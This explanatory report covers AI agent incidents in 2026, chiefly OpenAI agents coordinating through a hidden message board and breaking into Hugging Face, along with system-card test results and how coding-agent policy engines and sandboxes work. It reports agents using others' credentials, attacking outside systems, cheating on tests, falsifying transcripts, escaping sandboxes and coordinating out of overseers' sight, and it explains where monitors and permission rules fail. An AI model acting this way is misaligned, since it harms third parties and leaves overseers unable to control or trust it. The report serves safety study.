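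Erasing the notes didn't change what the models had learned. One of the research models had been in training while the first board existed, and on 8 July its agents found a way to leave messages in the rebuilt repository by using folders instead of files. By then OpenAI had removed the shared credentials from new work, and an agent started the new board without logging in. When OpenAI said the agents exploited no vulnerability, it was referring to the May board. It's less clear that the July board also relied on access the agents had permission to use.

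Use of the new board spread quickly among agents. In an ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, known as a flag, as proof. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this unsolved group. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when they were allowed to reason for longer.

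### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for others to use. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

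Using the exposed credentials falls between repurposing a permitted tool and exploiting a flaw. A working token lets an agent log in normally, but neither OpenAI nor the tokens' owners had allowed the agents to use them. One agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May to look for its missing protein file. This was much like the case in Anthropic's log where an agent searched for tokens after a login error, except that this agent used a stranger's account at another company. The Decoder reported that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised.

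Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. It gives the victim's view of the same events. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and recognised that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind it. It found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. It closed the intruder's route in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

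Hugging Face reconstructed what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company's staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

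Hugging Face's logs showed the order of events and most of the damage, but not who was responsible or why. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a test with some safeguards switched off, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. Anyone with only those logs could reasonably have assumed that a criminal was in charge.

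The agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network after 13 July and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI received an alert about this on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It announced its involvement on 21 July, more than seven weeks after its staff first saw an agent using the message board.

### What the agents wrote in their reasoning

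OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mainly covers the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

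They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. But once the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the agents on the board quickly joined it.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag that they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, but it agrees that worries about the scorer kept many of them going. In fact, OpenAI's version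 of the scorer didn't check how agents obtained their flags, and breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and noted that the outside service had nothing to do with its task. Another paused, reasoning that the user had asked it to attack the test software, not Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

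These passages rule out an honest mistake, at least for the agents that wrote them. Overeagerness isn't a good description either, because some agents gave up on their own tasks to help the group, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. This is closer to what Anthropic calls a misaligned model, and OpenAI itself describes the behaviour as misaligned.

However, the agents were taking a hacking test without the safeguards that customers' agents have, and OpenAI had given some of them far more time to reason than its products allow. OpenAI later found that its models were much less likely to attack outside systems when it added the instructions and software from its commercial products.

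The transcripts were not wholly reliable, because the agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. In this incident, an agent's reasoning could therefore be a better guide to its actions than the list of its commands.

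The investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but OpenAI kept some control over it. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and its comments led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not examine the origins of the board in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the company's response. The history of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although METR had called, before the assessment appeared, for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

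### Nineteen incidents but no rate

In September, OpenAI began publishing other cases of misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six reports. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later.

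In one of these, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money in it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September. The model had questioned whether it had permission, but decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. Spending money from a wallet is an ordinary operation, and a record of the payment alone would not show that the model had no right to make it.

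In another case, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning. The task's automated grader didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and marked some of the model's responses correct. On 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. A company that depends on AI models to find such incidents may therefore miss some.

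Dividing the 19 cases by the number of runs would not give a valid incident rate, because one incident can involve hundreds of agents and OpenAI doesn't publish every minor case. The number of known incidents also rose partly because OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. The concentration of incidents in May and June might reflect what OpenAI was training at the time or which records it searched most thoroughly.

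Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. SiliconANGLE reported in September that OpenAI had said neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. A company that has published no incidents may still have had some. In the accounts described here, OpenAI has published more incidents in detail than Anthropic has, but this could be because it discloses more or because its agents misbehave more.

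### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut off the agents' routes out of the affected research environment. In July, it blocked all outgoing network traffic from the environment and later removed the package repository from it. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack.

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and changed how staff should respond to alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had let the test continue after they found the message board. OpenAI's plans also list unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate an incident, so a team that finds another message board should no longer keep the discovery to itself.

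OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve how well the monitoring recognised this kind of behaviour. The claim is therefore plausible for a repeat of the same events, but weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of failure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked the company's new precautions to both the intrusion and the hacking ability of its next model. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to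 produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training of a frontier model. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk.

On 20 September, an agent working on a search task sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured part of its training environment. According to 日本時事新聞, the new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. OpenAI responded far faster than it had in May and June, although most of the delay now came after a person had started the review.

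OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its own containment. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the models had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Agents could still find channels for messages months after OpenAI had removed the package repository, at least when OpenAI asked them to look.

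OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, brings these measures together and divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they produce. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job automatically. Staff can also use a central system to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop it.

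The automatic stop would not have caught the first notes in May, because they never left OpenAI's network. The monitors would have had to detect from the agent's reasoning or actions that it was trying to contact other agents. The 35-second limit would not have helped, since the count starts only when someone gives the order.

Containment also becomes less useful once employees start working with a model. The model can then reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and parts of its internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a major change in the risk. Without this access, an agent would be safer but couldn't do much of the employees' work. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. It also generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on a reviewer model that checks potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

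## What red-team tests and system cards found

A test can produce a failure rate, unlike an incident report, because the developer chooses how many times to run a task and can count the failures. AI developers publish many of these results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe what it can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong.

A test for overreach usually begins with a harmless task, such as changing a record on a website. The testers add an obstacle, perhaps a login page for which the agent has no password, and leave it access to a tool or credential that would bypass the obstacle. The agent passes if it tells the user about the problem and fails if it uses the tool or credential without permission. The testers can then repeat the task with an instruction not to improvise and see whether the failures stop.

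Such tests show what an agent does when it is stuck. An agent that can finish its work the normal way has little reason to look for another, so a 50% failure rate in a test doesn't mean the agent oversteps in half of its everyday tasks.

### A broken exercise in 2024

OpenAI's system card for o1, a model it introduced in September 2024, describes an early and well-known case that came about by accident. In a security exercise, the model had to break into a program and retrieve a flag. The program was supposed to run in a container, a lightweight enclosed environment, but a fault in the test setup kept the container from starting, so the model had nothing to break into.

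The model searched the network for the missing target and found the container-management interface of the machine that hosted the containers. Administrators use this interface to start, stop and inspect containers, and the testers had left it reachable by mistake. The model found the broken container in the list and briefly tried to work out why it wouldn't start. It then used the interface to launch a new copy that revealed the flag.

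OpenAI considered this harmless and much like ordinary troubleshooting. It also noted that when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more access and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. The exercise had all the parts of a test for overreach, although nobody had designed it as one. But the task was an attack, so using an exposed interface was a smaller departure from the instructions than it would be in office work.

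### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, draws on tests and on hundreds of observations from employees who used early versions of the model for ordinary work. In one case, someone asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as another person's, and used it.

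Another time, the model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer and used a standard command-line program to ask a Slack bot in a public channel, posting from its user's account. Colleagues could have seen a message under the user's name that the user hadn't written. Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions, so the access controls didn't prevent this.

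Some of the other reports describe plain recklessness. The model thought a process it had started was broken, so it shut down every process its user was running on that system. It destroyed a user's existing changes in a code repository. It also used an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required a setting whose name included a warning that anyone using it for another purpose would be fired.

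These reports led Anthropic to build new tests. In one, the model worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would. Anthropic altered the environment to make the intended solution impossible and planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden interface or a credential that would get past a login page.

Opus 4.6 took the shortcuts Anthropic had planted slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it found other workarounds more often than earlier models did. When the task was to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it. When the task was to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. Its instructions were to use only the graphical interface, but it frequently got round broken web pages by running code or calling interfaces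 that the designers had exposed unintentionally.

Anthropic also used a monitor based on Opus 4.5 to check about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took while employees used it in Claude Code. The monitor found occasional cases of the kinds that staff had reported, and some in which Opus 4.6 chose overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic found nothing more concerning in the model's actions or reasoning.

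### Whether telling the model not to helps

In the graphical tests, Anthropic tried system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request) that encouraged overeager behaviour and others that discouraged it. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 kept overstepping even when the prompt discouraged it.

Instructions worked better in programming. Anthropic gave four models coding problems designed to be impossible and let them continue until they gave up or cheated, for instance by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. It then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model not to do this and to say so if a task was unreasonable.

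| Model | Cheated with minimal instructions | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

The prompt reduced cheating in every model, but each still cheated on at least a fifth of the problems after being told directly not to. The newer Opus model was only slightly less inclined to cheat than the older one, and its larger advantage came from following the instruction more often. The prompt both forbade cheating and offered the model an acceptable way to stop, and we can't tell from the figures which mattered more. The figures also measure cheating on tests, which is related to misusing administrative tools but isn't the same behaviour.

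A broader test used more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which tempted the model to overwrite a teammate's work or delete stored data. Opus 4.6 was more cautious than Opus 4.5 and more often warned users that their instructions would destroy something. Prompting it to follow instructions closely and check with the user when uncertain made it noticeably safer still. Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce unwanted actions the model took on its own initiative, but it had no equivalent fix for graphical interfaces. It is unclear why the same model responds to such a prompt in coding but not in graphical interfaces.

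### Claude Mythos Preview

The incidents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, were more serious. The model generally took reckless measures to complete a difficult task that a user had set, and in rare cases an early version seemed to hide what it had done. All the severe incidents involved early versions, which Anthropic had already found less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. A model can therefore take unwanted actions less often than its predecessor, yet take more serious ones.

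The final version of Mythos Preview improved considerably. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, reports that in a test of destructive actions on live production systems, Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2%, and the final Mythos Preview 0.8%. Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic had it continue existing Claude Code transcripts. In an automated audit, Anthropic found several cases in which Opus 4.6 took a destructive action without disclosing it, but none for the final Mythos Preview.

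Destructive failures fell by about two thirds between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while overeager workarounds in graphical interfaces became more common. Training a model not to delete things does not necessarily teach it not to send emails that nobody asked for. Claims that a new model is "safer" as an agent therefore need to specify the behaviour and the setting.

According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let employees use the model more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, because long tasks with network access are hard to reproduce in a test. Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved" but said reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely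 absent".

### Tests that ask the model to break out

In one of the Mythos Preview incidents, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox, and it did. The escape shows what the model could do, but it isn't evidence of overreach, because the model was following instructions. The model also leaked information in the process, which was unwanted and is why Anthropic lists the case.

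Other results are easy to misread in the same way. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but it had explicitly told the model to do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is worrying, but it concerns misuse, where a person asks for the harm.

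Hacking exercises are harder to classify because the testers ask the model to attack one system, and the overreach consists of acting on another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did in hacking tests at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. That is about 21% of runs, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

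Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents with a different cause. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real systems during a hacking exercise. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions could think a stranger's server was part of the exercise. That would be an honest mistake by Anthropic's definition, but it would not excuse a model that noticed the error and carried on.

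### Autumn 2026

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group of unwanted actions, some involving disabled checks, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal.

This rate is much lower than any of the test results, but the tests put an obstacle in front of the model every time, and most ordinary work contains none. An output may also be only one step in a long session. If each step independently had a 0.01% chance of such an action, a 200-step session would have about a 2% chance of at least one. The rate also excludes anything the monitoring missed.

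An outside partner that tested Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The next model in the line, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it was less prone to escape in controlled tests. The model was also better at finding vulnerabilities, so the decline probably wasn't due to a lack of skill.

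### Why agents reach for unintended tools

OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives the fullest explanation of this behaviour. After the intrusion, the company searched records of earlier training runs and found that agents probed and exploited their surroundings especially often when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or faulty.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that the site showed a particular time for its last update, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser was running with full administrator rights, and used them to gain control of the machine and change the time. It received a reward for this, which made the model more likely to explore the machine in later attempts.

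Another agent had to recreate a software library it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original program, copied the answer exactly, and earned a reward too. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was less elaborate. Agents looked up answers on public websites or in a project's saved history.

Such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. The increase is consistent with the rewards teaching the behaviour, but training also makes a model more capable, so it may just have got better at finding such routes. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can only earn a reward for a route it finds.

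The other cause OpenAI emphasises is persistence. It wants models to keep working on hard problems for a long time, and its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. As ordinary methods failed, they often turned to methods that were not allowed. Extra reasoning time made agents more likely to join the message board and to probe their sandbox. More time gives an agent more chances to solve a task properly, but if the task is impossible, the agent can only fail or do something the testers didn't intend.

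Neither cause is easy to remove. OpenAI often wants a model to find unexpected shortcuts, so it is hard to decide during training which ones to punish. OpenAI also tries to repair faulty training tasks, but its runs are so large that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors always leave some tasks that an agent can't solve as intended. These tasks resemble the broken exercise that o1 encountered in 2024, except that here the model learns from the outcome.

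It doesn't seem unusual for an agent to repurpose a tool because it is stuck, even if attacking another company is. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. The messages may well have been unusual, but o1 also kept going when faced with an impossible task, and Anthropic saw the same combination of impossible tasks and persistent models in its own tests, without any message board.

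The company plans to use reward models, which score an agent's behaviour during training, more heavily to discourage unsafe actions. It will also set severity thresholds for containing a model or correcting it partway through a run. These measures address the incentive more directly than a better sandbox would, but they depend on recognising unsafe actions even when the result is correct.

### Tests built from incidents

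Anthropic and OpenAI have both built new tests based on misbehaviour they first saw in use. Anthropic created its impossible graphical tasks after early reports about Opus 4.6. OpenAI built new tests after the long-running model opened a public pull request against instructions. OpenAI's existing tests had missed that model's behaviour, and the company warned that tests intended for shorter tasks may not show what happens when a model keeps trying for hours or days.

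To close this gap, OpenAI wrote adversarial tests based on failures it had observed. It reports that improving a model's results on these tests also made the model safer in use, but doesn't say by how much.

In OpenAI's replays, one of the actions that its new safeguards missed shows how hard overreach can be to score. The model launched a second Codex session with the usual restrictions switched off to reach a project-management tool, although it could have used the tool without doing so. The task was legitimate and the tool was the right one. A test that checked only whether the model reached the tool would have counted this as a success.

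After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built another evaluation, which measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym exercises. In preliminary experiments, using a commercial product's instructions and software could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100, compared with the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one account of the result and Codex in another.

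That is a far larger effect than Anthropic got from its prompt on impossible coding problems. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the result doesn't show that changing the instructions alone would have the same effect. The test also covers only one severe behaviour, attacks on infrastructure. A model that has stopped making such attacks might still use a colleague's token.

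### Recognised tests and self-graded results

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Anthropic studied the internal activity of Opus 4.6 and concluded that awareness of being tested might modestly reduce concerning behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. It estimated that a much less aware version would have behaved only slightly worse than the model it tested.

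Newer models appear to be more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 thought it was in a test and let this shape a substantive choice. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), notes that such signs appeared in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the decline in sandbox escapes would carry over to real work.

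The effect could also be the opposite, because a model may take more liberties with a company that it believes is fictional. In the four incidents in which Claude reached real systems, its instructions described a simulation.

The automated audit of Opus 4.6 used about 750 scenarios and around 100,000 queries to the model, far fewer than customers send. Anthropic acknowledges that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures. An action that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in the audit but could happen regularly after release.

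Laboratories also grade their own products, often with their own models. Opus 4.5 graded the coding scenarios in which Opus 4.6 outperformed it, and the monitor that checked employees' sessions was also based on Opus 4.5. An older model from the same company may apply the same standard of reasonable initiative as the newer one. AISI and Andon Labs, an AI testing company, also assessed Opus 4.6, which partly offsets this problem.

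Anthropic's searches have missed serious cases. In July 2026, it disclosed three of the four intrusions after an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth intrusion there in August. That intrusion dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had published its assessment of the model without knowing about it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

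## How command-level policy engines decide what may run

A policy engine is software that checks each command an agent proposes against written rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person to decide. It can sometimes stop a model from overstepping in use, while tests can only show how often the model does so. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes these rules from instructions in a prompt, which influence what the model tries but don't change what the software lets it do. The difference matters because models don't always follow instructions, as Anthropic's tests with impossible coding problems showed.

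### One command and three lists

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a design that many command-line agents share. The policy engine has a denylist, an allowlist, and an implicit ask-list that covers every other command. It passes commands on the ask-list to a person or a reviewer model.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent proposes a single line that runs the project's tests and then pushes the new code to a shared repository. The user has a rule that allows the tests but no rule about pushing. The engine splits the line into two commands and checks both against the deny rules. A match on either would block the whole line. Finding none, the engine checks the ask rules, which require the user's approval even for commands that an allow rule covers. Nothing matches there either, so it checks the allow rules. These must cover both commands, but they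 cover only the tests, so the engine prompts the user for approval.

The user can approve the push once, approve it and opt out of future prompts, or refuse. A user who refuses can add a comment explaining why, which the agent receives before it continues. If the user opts out of future prompts, Claude Code saves a new allow rule for the push, which applies to later sessions in the same repository. Allowlists therefore grow partly from users' answers to prompts. A user who approves a push for one bug fix may also be approving pushes for tasks they haven't thought of yet.

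In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model approves or blocks most actions that would otherwise need the user's permission, though actions that match an explicit ask rule still go to the user. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Prefixes, wildcards and parsing

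Codex matches commands by prefix, meaning the words they begin with. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for this feature, labels it experimental and gives an example that reads as follows without its comments and some of its test cases:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
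)
```

The first line creates a rule for commands that begin a certain way. The `pattern` line specifies that beginning, here `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request using GitHub's command-line program. The `decision` line makes Codex ask the user before running such a command outside the sandbox. The other options are "allow" and "forbidden". The `justification` line explains the rule, and Codex may show it in the prompt or in a refusal. The `match` line contains an example of a command the rule should cover. Codex checks this example when it loads the file, which catches a mistyped pattern before anyone relies on the rule.

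Codex splits the proposed command into words and compares them, in order, with the rule's pattern. Anything after the third word, such as the pull request number, does not affect the match.

Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, use wildcard patterns, in which an asterisk stands for any text. For example, `git log *` covers every command that displays a project's history, while `git *` also covers commands that publish or delete work. In Claude Code, `ls *` covers the program that lists files, but `ls*`, without the space, also covers lsof, a different program. Wildcards can test any part of a command, including a web address near the end, but Anthropic warns that patterns for such details are "fragile" because there are several ways to write the same request.

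Prempti applies rules from Falco, an open-source project for detecting suspicious behaviour on servers, to coding agents. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, explains that Prempti intercepts each action before it runs and tests it against conditions, which can refer to the tool's name, the command text, the file path and the agent's working directory. One published rule searches the whole shell command for signs that it feeds text straight into a shell to run as code. Other default rules deny access to stored cloud credentials, or ask the user when the agent goes outside the project directory.

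Parsing adds information about a command's structure. Claude Code recognises the symbols that join commands, finds commands nested inside others, and ignores a few harmless wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against its rules for editing. It also has built-in information about some programs. For example, it treats `find` as a read-only search tool but asks the user for approval if the command includes an option to delete what it finds.

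No engine can parse every command, and each handles the difficult ones differently. Codex splits only simple chains of plain words and treats a more complicated script as one command, so a rule that allows one step doesn't approve the script. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the agent's scanner returns an error instead of running a command it can't parse.

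### The same rules in different engines

The engines also differ in which rule they apply when several match. OpenCode's documentation suggests four rules, in this order: ask the user before running any shell command, allow the command that shows a repository's status, allow the command that shows changes to its files, and deny pushes. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so a status check runs without asking because its rule comes after the general one. If the general rule came last, it would override the other three, and OpenCode would ask before even a push instead of refusing it.

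Rule order does not matter in Claude Code. A matching deny rule overrides any ask rule, and a matching ask rule overrides any allow rule. The same four rules would therefore make it ask before running status checks too. Codex would also ask, because it applies the strictest matching decision. An administrator who copies the same rules from one agent to another can therefore change which commands may run without approval.

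| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | Command text, with wildcards | The first words of a command | Command text, with wildcards |
| Several rules match | Deny, then ask, then allow | The strictest decision wins | The last rule wins |
| The user has written no matching rule | Asks, except for read-only commands | Keeps the command in the sandbox | Allows it |

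The last row describes Claude Code's manual mode and Codex's usual approval setting. Until the user adds rules, OpenCode runs shell commands without asking. According to its documentation, the engine asks if no rule matches, but every OpenCode agent starts with a rule that allows everything, followed by a few exceptions for files that often contain credentials, so some rule always matches.

Companies can set rules that employees can't loosen. In Claude Code, a deny rule in administrator-managed settings overrides any allow rule a developer writes. OpenCode lets an organisation add policies that run after all other rules and can only block commands.

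### What the engine doesn't know

Chen and Lin point out that a deny rule matches the form of a command, not its effect on the computer. They also found that most real denylists miss some commands with the same effect as the ones they block. But even a complete list of commands would leave out facts that determine whether a particular use is harmful.

If an agent writes, compiles and starts a program, the policy engine Prempti receives the commands for compiling and starting it but doesn't observe what the program does. CNCF warns that Prempti is "not a sandbox" and recommends Falco's monitoring inside the operating system to observe the program's behavior.

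A command's effect also depends on the project's settings. A command to run the tests starts whatever the project defines as its tests, which might just check some arithmetic or might empty a database first. Claude Code accounts for one case of this kind by asking before a command moves to a different directory and runs git there, because the directory may contain hooks, which are scripts that git starts automatically.

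The most important limitation of a text rule is that it can't take the user's request into account. The fields that CNCF lists for Prempti describe the action and where it happens, but not what the user asked for. In the billing case at Anthropic, a rule could have matched the name of the administrative role but could not have compared the role with the request.

Reviewer models can fill some of these gaps if the software gives them the right facts. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages as well as the agent's actions. Before a command that could discard work, the software now also tells the reviewer whether the repository has uncommitted changes. Before a push, it now checks whether the destination is public, because a command that is routine in a private repository can leak information in a public one.

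A reviewer can also apply conditions that no list of commands could express. If a user tells Claude not to deploy until they have looked at the code, Anthropic's reviewer blocks deployments until the user lifts the condition. However, the reviewer finds the condition by rereading the conversation at each check, so the condition is lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which doesn't depend on the conversation but can't express a condition like "until I have looked at the code".

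### Why auto mode suspends interpreter permissions

An allow rule takes effect before the reviewer sees the command. This saves time when the rule covers something narrow, such as a code formatter. It causes a problem when the rule covers an interpreter, because a rule that allows Python with any arguments allows any Python program. Such a program can delete files or send data over the network without using another command that the rules would recognise.

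Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had rules allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which it considers practically equivalent. If those rules stayed active, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the reviewer for nearly half of these users.

Claude Code therefore ignores these broad rules while auto mode is on, along with rules that let package managers run a project's scripts or let the agent start other agents. Narrow rules, such as one that allows only the project's tests, stay in effect. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to set aside "will inevitably be incomplete".

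The suspended rules may have worked well enough in manual mode, where allowing Python spares the user dozens of questions about harmless scripts. In auto mode the reviewer answers those questions, so suspending the rules inconveniences the user little beyond the short delay each check adds.

### Limits on what a command can reach

Lecture slides from UT Austin divide an agent's permissions into two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Policy engines mostly deal with the second question, while a sandbox deals with the first.

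Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to restrict a command and every program it starts. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any others the user has added. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against an allowlist that starts empty. If a script tries to overwrite a file in the user's home directory, the operating system blocks the write, even though the script was never checked against a rule.

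On a user's own computer, OpenAI's Codex runs by default in a sandbox with network access off. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it, and it doesn't work directly on Windows. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools and connected services still depend on permission rules. Users who want one boundary around everything can run the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

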